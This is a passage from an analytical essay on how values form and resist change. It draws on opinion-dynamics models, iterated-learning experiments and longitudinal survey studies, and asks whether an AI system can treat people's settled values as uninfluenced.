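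In this model, people's values depend on present influence if they are open and on early influence if they filter. The twins would have stayed at 5 only if their filter had rejected both advisers from the first message. Mercier's open vigilance accepts far too much to be such a filter.

### Groups in which everybody filters

In real life, the people who send the messages change their minds too, and models of bounded confidence include this. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues simulated a population in which two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold, each moves toward the other. Otherwise, neither changes. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, everyone moves at the same time to the average of all opinions close enough to their own.

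With a high threshold, the simulated people converge on a single opinion near the original average. With a low one, they form clusters and stop influencing anyone outside their own. Deffuant and colleagues estimate the largest number of clusters as roughly 1 divided by twice the threshold, so a threshold of a tenth of the opinion scale would produce about five. Each person ends up resisting influence from every other cluster, although her position came from repeated compromise with other people.

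Like Ida and Nora, simulated people who start about halfway between two final clusters can end up in either, depending on whom they meet. Deffuant and colleagues found that this happens much less when people change in smaller steps, because they then tend to join the nearest cluster. Where they end up still depends on where they started, so if their parents chose the starting point, their final values are not uninfluenced.

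In Deffuant and colleagues' model, two people talk only if the distance between their opinions is below a threshold. Coppock's finding that opposed groups move in parallel does not count against this kind of filter, because the participants could not choose what to read.

Parallel movement can also occur when people filter what they read. Suppose the twins cross a twentieth of the gap to distant messages instead of ignoring them. Ida ends up swinging between about 7.4 and 7.7, and Nora between about 2.3 and 2.6. Each time the teacher speaks, both twins move about 0.3 points toward her, because Nora crosses half of a short gap and Ida crosses a twentieth of a long one. The exact match depends on the symmetry of the example, and Coppock's participants were probably reading less familiar arguments. Still, a researcher who saw the twins move in parallel would be wrong to infer that distance didn't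 affect how they listened.

*Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022) describes bounded confidence as one of the few mechanisms in the field with some validation from computerised experiments. However, the result for the twins may not hold for people with several connected attitudes. In *Openness Leads to Opinion Stability and Narrowness to Volatility*, Huet and Deffuant (2010) modelled pairs of people who discuss one important attitude and one secondary attitude, and who respond to each other mainly according to how much they agree on the important one. In this model, the narrow-minded people had the more volatile opinions.

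### People who return to an anchor

Ida never goes back to 5 after her grandmother has moved her. By contrast, people mostly did go back in the experiments of Coppock and of Hackenburg and colleagues. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which people return because part of them never leaves:

V(t+1) = A W V(t) + (I − A) V(0)

V(t) lists everyone's values at step t, and V(0) lists their starting values. W contains the weights people give one another, with each person's weights adding up to 1. A contains each person's susceptibility to social influence, which ranges from 0 to 1, and I is the identity matrix. At every step, a person with susceptibility 0.2 takes a fifth of her new value from the people she listens to and four fifths from her starting value.

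Say that she began at 10 and listens only to a source fixed at 0. Her new value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she stays at 8 for as long as the source goes on talking. When the source leaves and she has only herself to listen to, she moves to 9.6, then 9.92, and so back to 10. (Friedkin and Johnsen usually assumed that the less susceptible a person is, the more weight she also gives to her own current view. On that assumption she would only fall to about 9.5.)

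In a group, such anchors produce lasting disagreement. Hegselmann and Krause give an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a longer scale, and the third listens to nobody. They settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without anchors, all four would end up at 75. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that researchers have validated this model, unlike most of its rivals, in experiments with small and medium-sized groups.

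This model best suits a defender of the uninfluenced core, because its people give way a little under pressure and then recover a value that is in a plain sense their own. But the equation takes V(0) as given, and sources differ on what it represents. The overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls it an "innate opinion" that stays fixed and private. In *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), it is the opinion someone holds when a discussion begins. According to the *Tutorial*, Friedkin and Johnsen assumed that past outside conditions had formed each person's V(0), so that it contains information about the group's history. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the same explanation.

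These papers all use essentially the same equation, so a good fit to the data can't show which description is right. Someone who first met Ida at 8 and fitted the model to her later behaviour would record 8 as her anchor. Calling that anchor innate would mistake her grandmother's influence for part of her nature.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether the anchor moves. If the woman who fell from 10 to 8 takes 8 as her starting point for the next discussion with the same source, she will fall to 6.4, then to 5.12, and after ten discussions to about 1. Much smaller changes to the anchor could have a similar effect over more discussions. Suppose a seventh of each 20% shift became a permanent change in her anchor, which is about the share that survived in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The anchor would then fall from 10 to 5 after about two dozen discussions, though each discussion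 would seem to have only a small effect that mostly faded. Nobody has shown that these remainders last or add up, but the experiments that found the fading don't rule it out.

In some models, the anchor moves from the start. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, treat a personal AI assistant as an anchor that follows its user's past values.

### Becoming harder to move without depending on order

Some people are hard to persuade because they have already heard a lot. An ideal Bayesian multiplies her odds by a number that reflects the strength of each new piece of evidence, and since 3 × 2 equals 2 × 3, the order of the evidence doesn't affect her final odds. This holds for a fixed body of evidence, provided that her judgment of each piece's strength doesn't depend on when she encountered it.

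The twins could be Bayesians of this kind. Suppose each twin treats her starting view and every message as equally rough measurements of the right answer. Her view at any point is then the average of her starting view and the messages so far. Ida moves from 5 to 6.5 when she hears her grandmother, and back to 5 when she hears the teacher. Nora, who hears the teacher first, moves to 3.5 and then back to 5. After twenty messages, another message of 2 would move either twin by only 0.14 points. They have become very resistant, and the order in which they heard their advisers has had no lasting effect.

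The messages still influenced them. If fifteen of the twenty had come from their grandmother, they would both be at about 6.4. In Page's terms this is phat dependence rather than path dependence, because the result depends on which messages they received but not on the order.

The Bayesian twins give their first message a weight of one half, the next a third, then a quarter. The weights shrink at exactly the right rate for all messages to count equally in the end. Hegselmann and Krause use what they call the "hardening of positions" to show what happens when the weights shrink faster. In their example, one person never changes his view, and the other gives it weights of a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. She never moves more than halfway to his view, however long he talks. With weights of a half, a third, a quarter and so on, she would have come round to it completely.

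If the person who closes up faster hears a different adviser each time, the first message permanently keeps twice the weight of the second and more than three times the weight of the third. So values can depend on the order of messages even without a filter based on distance or content. People only need to be very open as children and close up faster than their experience would justify, roughly as they do with languages.

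Order-independence also requires people to reassess what they were told earlier when they learn more about who told them. Suppose a girl decides at fifteen that her teacher is a fool, and learns at thirty that he was right about several things. An ideal Bayesian would then give more credit to everything else he told her, but most of us would have forgotten what he said.

### When people misread the evidence against them

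*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) gives the example of a teacher who wants to know whether Marta or Bart is the cleverer pupil. He starts with no opinion, and each piece of evidence is more likely than not to point to the right answer. Once he leans toward one pupil, he misreads some of the evidence for the other as further support for his favourite. He doesn't know that he does this, but he is otherwise an ideal Bayesian and updates correctly on what he thinks he has seen.

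If he never misreads evidence, only the number of pieces on each side matters. If he always misreads contrary evidence, the first piece determines which answer he believes. Between these extremes, Rabin and Schrag prove that he can end up practically certain of the wrong answer even after an infinite amount of evidence. He can do so if the probability that he misreads a contrary piece is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the probability that a piece of evidence points the right way.

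Suppose the evidence is right three times out of four and he misreads half of what contradicts him. If he leans the wrong way, he will see support for his view 62.5% of the time, because a quarter of the evidence really supports it and he misreads half of the rest. He has a 40% chance of never returning to an open mind if he leans slightly the wrong way, and about an 86% chance if he leans slightly the right way. Overall, he ends up certain of the wrong answer about 13% of the time.

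That average combines two very different risks. On the same figures, a teacher whose first piece of evidence was misleading has a 48% chance of lifelong error, while one whose first piece was sound has a 2% chance, even though both receive evidence of the same quality for ever afterwards.

A teacher with evidence this good will always reach the truth eventually if he misreads less than a third of what contradicts him. But if the evidence is right only 55% of the time, misreading a tenth is enough to leave some people permanently wrong. An initial lean toward the wrong answer makes permanent error much more likely. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, someone starts out 60% confident of the wrong answer, gets evidence that is right about 55% of the time and misreads a third of what contradicts her. She has nearly an 80% chance of never changing her mind.

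Observation does little to correct values, so they probably belong at the weak-evidence end. The model also assumes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers deny for values. If those philosophers are right, nobody ends up with mistaken values, but two people who receive the same evidence in different orders could still become certain of opposite things.

They also find that an observer should take someone with a strong conviction to be overconfident if she has held it from the beginning, because she has had the longest time to misread evidence in its favour. A recent convert is more likely to be underconfident, because she had to overcome her own bias to change her mind. A designer who treats the longest-held and firmest values as the most trustworthy would therefore be relying on the values this bias had protected longest.

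There is decent evidence that people do misread in this way, but it concerns beliefs. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) in which 70 undergraduates judged a nine-year-old girl's reading. Those who saw her playing in what looked like a well-off suburb put her at a grade level of 4.29, and those who saw her in what looked like a poor part of a city put her at 3.90. Others from each group also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, and their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

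In a better-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same research, and each side reported becoming more convinced. This finding conflicts with Coppock's results. It is also weaker evidence that order matters because, as Rabin and Schrag point out, people who already disagree may be disposed to read evidence differently, whatever they heard first. Darley and Gross avoided this problem by creating the different first impressions themselves in two similar groups.

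First impressions also last among professionals. Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) found in *First Impression Bias* that if a company had done especially well in the year before a stock analyst began to follow it, the analyst's later forecasts were too optimistic. An especially bad year made the forecasts too pessimistic, and this effect was larger and lasted longer. In experiments on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found evidence that people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe about an adviser. People probably make similar mistakes about values, but nobody has run the corresponding test.

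### Observations that would tell the models apart

In all of these models, a settled adult can respond very little to a message. The models differ in what would happen if she had heard the same messages in another order, or if the messages stopped.

| Model | One opposing message to a settled adult | Same messages, opposite order | All messages stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance filter | little or no effect | may end far apart | she stays where she is |
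| No filter, low acceptance | small effect | almost no difference after many messages | she stays where she is |
| Fixed anchor | small effect | no lasting difference | she returns to the anchor |
| Ideal Bayesian | small effect after much evidence | no difference | she stays where she is |
| Confirmation bias | tiny effect, sometimes backwards | may end certain of opposite things | she stays where she is |

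Fading effects would favour the fixed anchor only if nothing else pulled people back. When the teacher moves Ida by 0.3 points, her grandmother's next message undoes the change, so a follow-up survey would show the same fading as for someone with an anchor. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to remove the grandmother's influence as well as the teacher's. The Bulgarian speaker whose grammar recovered after three weeks at home doesn't settle the matter either, because she was surrounded by people speaking Bulgarian.

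Varying how far the message is from the listener's position would help distinguish a fixed anchor, where more extreme sources have larger effects, from a distance filter, where the effect grows at first and then collapses. Researchers could also compare one extreme message with a series of gradual steps toward it, since the series should work far better on someone like Ida. Both experiments are feasible with adults and would show a good deal about the filter, but they would not show how Ida came to be at 8.

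To test for path dependence, researchers have to vary what people hear first and then give them the same later influences. A short persuasion experiment randomises only the latest message. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in their upbringing, schooling and past reading, so the difference between them measures the effect of the message well but can't show the effects of upbringing. A larger experiment would not help, because adding participants would only match the two groups' histories more closely.

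Researchers would also have to follow the people for a long time, because dependence on early influence can wear off. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* notes that the results of bounded-confidence models depend strongly on where people start, and that random noise can weaken this dependence. If people occasionally change their minds for reasons unconnected with any message, a few will cross from one basin of attraction to the other, and after enough crossings, where anyone began may no longer matter. In some models of iterated learning, where each generation learns from the one before, the starting point eventually has no effect at all. But if crossings are so rare that they take a thousand years, Ida will stay close to 8 for the rest of her life.

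## When the filter decides the outcome and history drops out

Ida and Nora end up far apart because each keeps the effects of the first message she heard for the rest of her life. But values also pass from one person to the next, and a new learner doesn't share her teacher's past. A long chain of learners can therefore lose the effects of early influence even when each person in it would keep them.

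Researchers call this process iterated learning. A learner watches what someone else says or does, guesses the rule behind it, and speaks or acts on that guess. The next learner sees only this behaviour and does the same. Most of the research concerns language, which children learn from adults who learned it from other adults.

Griffiths and Kalish, in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if all the learners are Bayesians with the same prior. They suggest thinking of the prior as a kind of filter that sets how much evidence a learner needs before she adopts a hypothesis. They prove that, under certain conditions, only this filter matters in the long run, not what the first learner believed. This is about as much support as a defender of the uninfluenced baseline could hope for from a mathematical model.

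### Two rules for dividing a cake

Suppose every family divides cake by one of two rules. The equal rule gives all the children the same amount, and the eldest rule gives the oldest child the biggest slice. Parents follow their own rule nine times out of ten and otherwise slip into the other one. Each child sees a single division, infers which rule produced it, and follows that rule as an adult. Every child starts with a prior of 0.8 on the equal rule.

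If a child sees an equal division, the equal rule gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the eldest rule gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Her probability for the equal rule is therefore 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. If she sees an unequal division, the equal rule gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the eldest rule gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so her probability for the equal rule falls to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308.

These new probabilities are her posterior. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners sample from it, which means that they adopt each rule with the probability they assign to it. Of 1,000 children who saw an equal division, about 973 would adopt the equal rule and 27 the eldest rule. (This may sound odd, but Griffiths and Kalish point out that people's choices in learning experiments often match probabilities in this way.) We can now work out the chance that a child adopts the equal rule:

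- if her parent follows the equal rule: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906
- if her parent follows the eldest rule: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

Repeating the calculation for many families gives the share that follow the equal rule in each generation.

| Generation | Founders followed the equal rule | Founders followed the eldest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90.6% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 57.3% |
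| 3 | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

The founder's choice enters the chain only once, and the prior then affects every generation. The gap between the columns shrinks to 53% of its size in each generation, and both approach the prior of 80%. Once 80% of parents follow the equal rule, 74% of children see an equal division and 26% see an unequal one. The share of children who adopt the equal rule is then 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8, so it stays at 80%. The same holds for any number of hypotheses and any amount of data. If teachers' hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, each possible set of data appears as often as expected under the prior, and the learners' posteriors average out to the prior again.

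Children who had never seen a cake divided would have only their prior to rely on, and 80% of them would choose the equal rule. So after ten generations the group's values are distributed as if no parent had ever influenced a child, although every member learned her rule from a parent. This matches the uninfluenced baseline claimed in step 4 of the argument. But the founders' influence fades because children often fail to copy their parents, which has nothing to do with resistance.

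The match also holds only for the group. Even in the hundredth generation, a girl has a 91% chance of adopting the equal rule if her mother follows it, and a 37% chance if her mother doesn't. An AI system that served this girl's own rule would still be serving a rule that depended heavily on her mother's.

The theorem also doesn't imply that history will drop out quickly. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) shows that chains converge more slowly when the data are more informative. If parents broke their own rule only once in a hundred times, the families founded on the eldest rule would need about 11 generations to get halfway to 80%, or roughly 275 years at 25 years a generation. If parents never broke their rule, each family would keep its founder's rule forever.

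The cake example also obscures a difference between languages and values. A child who works out which language her parents speak will normally speak it too, but if she works out that her father favours the eldest, she may decide that he is unfair. Inferring his value gives her a belief about him, and the model simply assumes that she then adopts the value.

### An experiment with coloured bars

In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested the prediction on 288 psychology undergraduates in Louisiana. In each trial, a student saw a blue bar and had to set the height of a red bar to go with its width. During the first 50 trials, which were practice, a yellow bar then showed the correct height. The student then did another 50 trials without this feedback, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student, although nobody told the students this.

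The students formed 32 families of nine generations. In eight families, the first student learned a straight-line relationship in which wider bars went with taller ones. In another eight, wider bars went with shorter ones. Eight families started with a U-shaped relationship, and eight with widths and heights paired at random. Earlier experiments had suggested that people expect a rising line, since they guess it first and need the least practice to learn it.

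In 28 of the 32 families, the students' answers eventually formed a rising line, usually within a few generations. The other four families were producing a falling line when the experiment ended after nine generations. Three of those four were among the eight families that had started with a falling line. Kalish and colleagues say that confirming that the families had converged would take much more data.

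This is good evidence that a chain of people can lose the information it started with, but much weaker evidence about where people's shared expectations come from. All of these students had presumably had years of mathematics lessons and noticed that bigger packages tend to weigh more and cost more. Their preference for a rising line may be part of human nature, or they may have learned it before the experiment, and the results would have been the same in either case.

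Kalish and colleagues suggest that social norms, legends and religious concepts also come to fit people's biases. This is plausible, but the participants in the experiment had no reason to care how tall the red bar should be.

### Learners who do not meet the conditions

The theorem requires that learners know how their data arose, calculate perfectly and sample from their posteriors. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, conclude that chains converge to the prior only in exceptional cases, and they doubt that human language learning is one of them.

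Suppose each child adopts the more probable rule instead of sampling. A child who sees an equal division adopts the equal rule, and a child who sees an unequal division adopts the eldest rule, which she now thinks 69% probable. The children therefore copy whatever they see, so in the long run half of them follow each rule and the prior of 0.8 has no effect. If parents slipped more than one time in five, a single unequal division would not convince a child, and everyone after the founder would follow the equal rule.

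Learners of this kind can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose half the cake divisions give no clue about the rule because the children are all the same age. A child who sees one of these relies on her prior and picks the equal rule. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, about 92% of families will then follow the equal rule in the long run, and the figure would be the same if the prior were 0.51 instead of 0.8.

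We therefore can't infer from a value's popularity that human nature strongly favours it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes this point about grammar, arguing that weak learning biases may be enough to produce features that nearly every language shares. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, agree that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate, but add that the relationship between biases and languages is not straightforward.

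In these examples the outcome still doesn't depend on history, including the founder's rule, but it no longer matches what people would choose without any teaching.

History matters again when children learn from several people. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) models a very large population with two languages, in which each learner hears three sentences and then samples one language from her posterior. The prior favours one language, giving it a probability of 0.6, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. If a learner hears all three sentences from one speaker, 60% of the population ends up speaking the favoured language, as the theorem predicts. If each sentence comes from a speaker chosen at random, nearly everyone ends up speaking the favoured language when more than about 44.65% of people spoke it at the start, and it almost disappears when fewer did.

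This happens because each learner assumes that all her data come from a single language. If she hears two sentences from one language and one from the other, she treats the odd one out as a mistake. On Smith's figures, she then adopts the majority language with 97% probability if it is the favoured one and 93% if it isn't, so the majority grows each generation. Smith suggests that the original result might return if learners allowed for their teachers speaking different languages.

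So two villages with the same psychology could end up with opposite values because 46% of one and 43% of the other started out with the favoured value. Most children learn values from more than one person, as Ida and Nora did from their grandmother and their teacher. Whether this makes history matter again depends on how children make sense of disagreement between the people they learn from, which the theorem doesn't cover. A universal filter is therefore not enough to make values independent of history.

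The result also changes when people have different priors. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, simulated people learning how often to follow a grammatical rule. In one simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% were almost certain that the rule should always apply. On average, the learners expected to follow the rule about 52% of the time, but they ended up following it almost 80% of the time. The committed learners hardly adjusted to the others, who adjusted a great deal to them.

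Ferdinand and Zuidema, however, found that samplers with different priors settled at a simple average, so the effect seems to depend on how researchers set up the model. But if Navarro and colleagues' version is closer to real life, a society's settled values may mostly reflect its least flexible members. A designer could then find no trace of the society's starting point in those values and still be wrong to treat them as everyone's.

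### When people inherit the filter too

In the examples so far, nothing in the chain changed the learners' priors. The theorem likewise assumes that every learner has the same prior, whatever her teacher believed. The defender's argument depends on this assumption. If people learn their priors from others in the chain, showing that the prior decides the outcome doesn't rule out that history decides it too, by shaping the prior.

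Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate. In their model it includes everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, such as the limits of her memory and what she has learned in other areas of life. In their 2005 paper they say priors reflect experience with other, independent sources of evidence. Navarro and colleagues also count previous experience among the reasons people's priors differ. Adults learning a second language, for example, may bring expectations from their first.

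In a hypothetical pair of towns, schools teach children different attitudes before they see a cake divided. Schools in the first town praise fairness, which gives every child a prior of 0.8 for the equal rule, while schools in the second praise respect for age, which gives a prior of 0.2. Whatever their founders did, families will settle at 80% in the first town and 20% in the second. These results depend on the schools, but a researcher who studied only one town would find that the families' ancestors made no lasting difference and might conclude that human nature had produced the result.

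Parents can also pass on the prior themselves. Suppose each child adopts her parent's confidence in the equal rule as her prior, then treats the parent's next division of a cake as fresh evidence. If the founder's confidence is 0.8, her child's confidence will be either 0.973 or 0.308 after seeing one division. The average is still 0.8, but each family's confidence keeps moving up or down until it settles near certainty in one rule or the other. In the long run, 80% of these families become practically certain of the equal rule and 20% of the eldest rule. If the founders had started at 0.3, only 30% would have ended up certain of the equal rule. The founder's view therefore has a permanent effect, as do a few chance divisions in the early generations.

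The child mistakenly counts her parent's view twice. Navarro and colleagues describe a similar mistake among jurors who can each see the previous juror's vote. After the trial, each juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. They all attended the same trial, so the vote each juror sees isn't independent evidence. If they treat it as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time, in the long run they vote for the plaintiff 67% of the time. It is probably even harder for children than for jurors to notice that a parent's example and their own first convictions have the same source.

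For values, much depends on whether people learn their filter from the same people whose messages they later use it to judge. The theory of vigilance suggests that they partly do, since much of what listeners check a message against came from their parents. This part of the filter can't count as a fixed prior. Neither can the twins' distance filter, because it depends on where earlier messages have left their views.

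A defender could reply that some deeper part of the filter is untaught and the same in everyone. An infant's preference for kind people over cruel ones might be an example. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the theorem can't provide evidence for such a prior because it assumes one.

### Cultural attraction

Some anthropologists and psychologists have argued for a shared prior of this sort without relying on Bayesian learners. The best known is Dan Sperber, who also helped develop the theory of vigilance. He thinks people rebuild the stories, customs and ideas they meet rather than just copying them, and tend to change them in similar ways. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that researchers have made progress by treating cultural change as selection among items, but that this leaves out how people rebuild those items as they pass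 them on.

If people tend to change an idea toward a particular form, versions of the idea will cluster around that form, which Sperber calls an attractor. According to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, he and his colleagues explain such clusters mainly by universal features of human thinking. They use these features to account for similarities between cultures in religion, in how people classify one another and in how they reason about plants and animals. Sperber also defends the stronger claim that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, each working largely on its own. A defender of history-independent values doesn't need that claim, because it would be enough if people everywhere tended to rebuild certain values in the same direction.

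But finding an attractor doesn't show why it exists. *What are cultural attractors?* quotes Sperber's definition of an attractor as an abstract statistical construct. An attractor in this sense describes a pattern in how ideas change but doesn't cause it. Suppose a hundred societies started with different rules for sharing food and all drifted toward equal shares. Shared psychology could explain this, but so could similar living conditions, trade between the societies, or contact with the same missionaries. The defender would have to rule out the last three, since each makes the outcome depend on something that happened to those societies.

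### What a shared psychology would and would not justify

Suppose some values pass this test, and shared psychology draws people toward them from every starting point, as the bowl draws the marble. Care for one's children is a plausible candidate. A designer who served such values would have less reason to worry that he was favoring values people hold only because of historical accident.

These values would still have causes that nobody chose. Evolution shaped the psychology behind them, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, which may include suspicion of strangers as well as love of children. That psychology also has to develop in each child, and it could develop differently in a child whom nobody fed or held. So even these values would be uninfluenced only in the limited sense that other people's messages had not decided what they were.

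Convergence also favors values that are easy to acquire, whether or not they are good. In the bar experiment, eight families started with a U-shaped relationship, and the first student in each was told the correct heights. All eight families ended up with a rising line, which was easier to learn but was the wrong answer to the original problem.

Some values may be like the U. The principle that an accused person is innocent until proven guilty doesn't come easily to an angry crowd, and each generation may have to learn it from the one before. If people stopped teaching it carefully, a chain of learners might drift back to something simpler. People who value the principle now could reasonably object to an AI system that served only the values people return to on their own.

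## Evidence on how resistant values were formed

To find out where people's firm convictions came from, researchers have to follow people for years or compare groups who grew up under different influences. Most of these studies measure attitudes, such as views on abortion or women's place in the workforce. They mix values with beliefs, but attitudes like these are closer to values than the choice of a candidate is.

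### Changes that last and changes that fade

Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey followed three groups of American adults and interviewed each group three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to compare two accounts of how people answer the same question over time:

- active updating: answer now = last answer + new influences
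- settled disposition: answer now = personal constant + passing influences

Suppose a woman scores 2 on a question about working mothers in 2008 and 4 in 2010. If she is actively updating, the best guess for 2012 is 4, because whatever moved her is still with her. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess is 3, because each earlier answer is an equally good sign of her constant. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

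expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a baseline, β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 fits active updating.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would still have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. This estimate is slightly too low, because some of the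 129 may also have made a lasting change. If everyone whose change lasted repeated the new answer, about 37 people made a lasting change, which is still under 2% of the sample.

About 40% of the 183 questions examined this way showed no sign of lasting change, and no more than 5% of people appeared to change permanently on any question. The clearest exceptions have fairly obvious explanations. Views on gay rights moved while leading politicians were changing their own positions. Confidence in the executive branch moved because people were judging a new president. Changes in party membership and churchgoing also tended to last, probably because a new congregation or circle of friends helps sustain the change.

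Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same questions with a method that uses all three answers rather than only predicting the last. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. A settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71% of cases and an active-updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Lasting change in a small minority of respondents could be enough to make the active-updating model fit best. Even so, the results favoured that model in all three groups on only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, and kept a gun at home, where, as Vaisey and Kiley remark, it stays until someone gets rid of it.

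These results fit the idea that adults' views are hard to change for long. They don't show that adults hold strong opinions, because someone whose answers vary at random around an average also counts as having a settled disposition. Answers about racial stereotypes were so erratic that Kiley and Vaisey doubt those questions are worth asking repeatedly.

### The contents of the personal constant

The personal constant is a fixed quantity to which people return, and nothing that happens during the survey changes it. But it is fixed only from the first interview onward, so it may reflect earlier influences and does not necessarily measure an uninfluenced baseline.

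Four women might all strongly disapprove of divorce at every interview, but for different reasons. One has a cautious temperament, due largely to her genes. Another learned her view from her mother. The third changed her mind at 45, when her brother's marriage broke up, and the fourth tends to pick the strongest answer to any question. The model gives all four the same constant. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that with three interviews they can't distinguish the fourth woman's habit from a real disposition without untestable assumptions. They also can't tell the other three apart, because whatever made these women differ happened before the survey began.

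Vaisey and Kiley describe settled dispositions as ones that people develop before adulthood, and connect them with early upbringing. On this interpretation, the constant mostly reflects influence. Their data only partly support this interpretation, because many respondents were well over 18 when first surveyed, and their dispositions could have settled at any earlier age.

Age differences offer a little evidence about how resistant values were formed. Of the 108 questions that showed any lasting change in the 2020 study, 22 differed fairly consistently by age. On most of those 22, people aged 30 or under changed more. On some, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after 30. This looks like a period of learning that ends, but it isn't proof, because changes that aren't learned, such as growth in height, also stop at a certain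 age. And on eight questions older respondents changed more, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about in their early twenties.

One of the questions that did show some lasting change was whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, which is closer to a pure value than almost anything else in the survey. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may change people's answers. If so, the experience of raising a child may change even a value that no argument could shift.

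The constant may also partly reflect current influences. Like Ida with her grandmother, a woman may return to her usual view only because her husband, friends and church keep drawing her back to it.

### Following people for longer

Four years is a short time to look for change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer surveys from Australia, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like. His model gave each person their own starting level and slope, so people could drift steadily in different directions. He found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, and that these changes depend partly on their earlier experiences.

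Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's numbers and the earlier ones are fairly close. The earlier studies tested whether anybody changes, and a study with enough people and years will nearly always find that somebody does. Edelmann and colleagues instead calculated how much of the lasting difference between people comes from change during the survey, using 609 questions from all the surveys the other researchers had used.

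| Study | Length of the surveys | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 4 years | no lasting change on about 40% of questions |
| Vaisey and Kiley | 4 years | settled dispositions fit best in 71% of cases, active updating in 16% |
| Lersch | 3 to 36 years | gradual personal change fits best on 297 of 428 measures, settled dispositions on 112 |
| Edelmann and colleagues | all of the above | change during the survey makes up about 9% of lasting differences on a typical question |

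According to Edelmann and colleagues, the people in Lersch's surveys moved on average only about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in ten years. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that pace for fifty years would go from the middle of the population to a position beyond about 64% of it. That change is noticeable over a lifetime, but a four-year survey would almost certainly miss it. Inferring an uninfluenced baseline from resistance requires assuming that such small shifts cancel out, and Lersch's results suggest that some of them don't.

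The other 91% of lasting differences were already there when the surveys began. Edelmann and colleagues note that this share includes the effects of everything a person had experienced by then, which could include retirement for someone who joined a survey after retiring. They also found that Americans with a college degree changed less than other Americans on more than 80% of the questions. They think college may settle people's views instead of making them more open to new information. If they are right, people can acquire resistance from an institution. But the comparison can't rule out that people who go to college were already different beforehand.

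### Generations that settle in different places

A society's views can change even if few adults change theirs. In 1972, according to Kiley and Vaisey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults rarely change their minds for good, most of this shift must have come from younger people with different views replacing older people who died. Kiley and Vaisey think this is how most cultural change happens, and that it explains the recent growth in support for legal marijuana.

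This is a reason to think settled dispositions are largely acquired. The genes of a large population hardly change in thirty years, so if young Americans in 2000 settled on a different view of interracial marriage than their grandparents had, their surroundings must have differed in some way. Anyone who cites the stability of adults' values as evidence that those values are uninfluenced therefore has to explain why the young settled on different ones. But this inference covers only differences between generations. Two people of the same age may still disagree about marriage partly because they were born with different temperaments.

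It also doesn't show which influences formed these values. To narrow this down, we need a case where one generation had unusual influences that we know a good deal about.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

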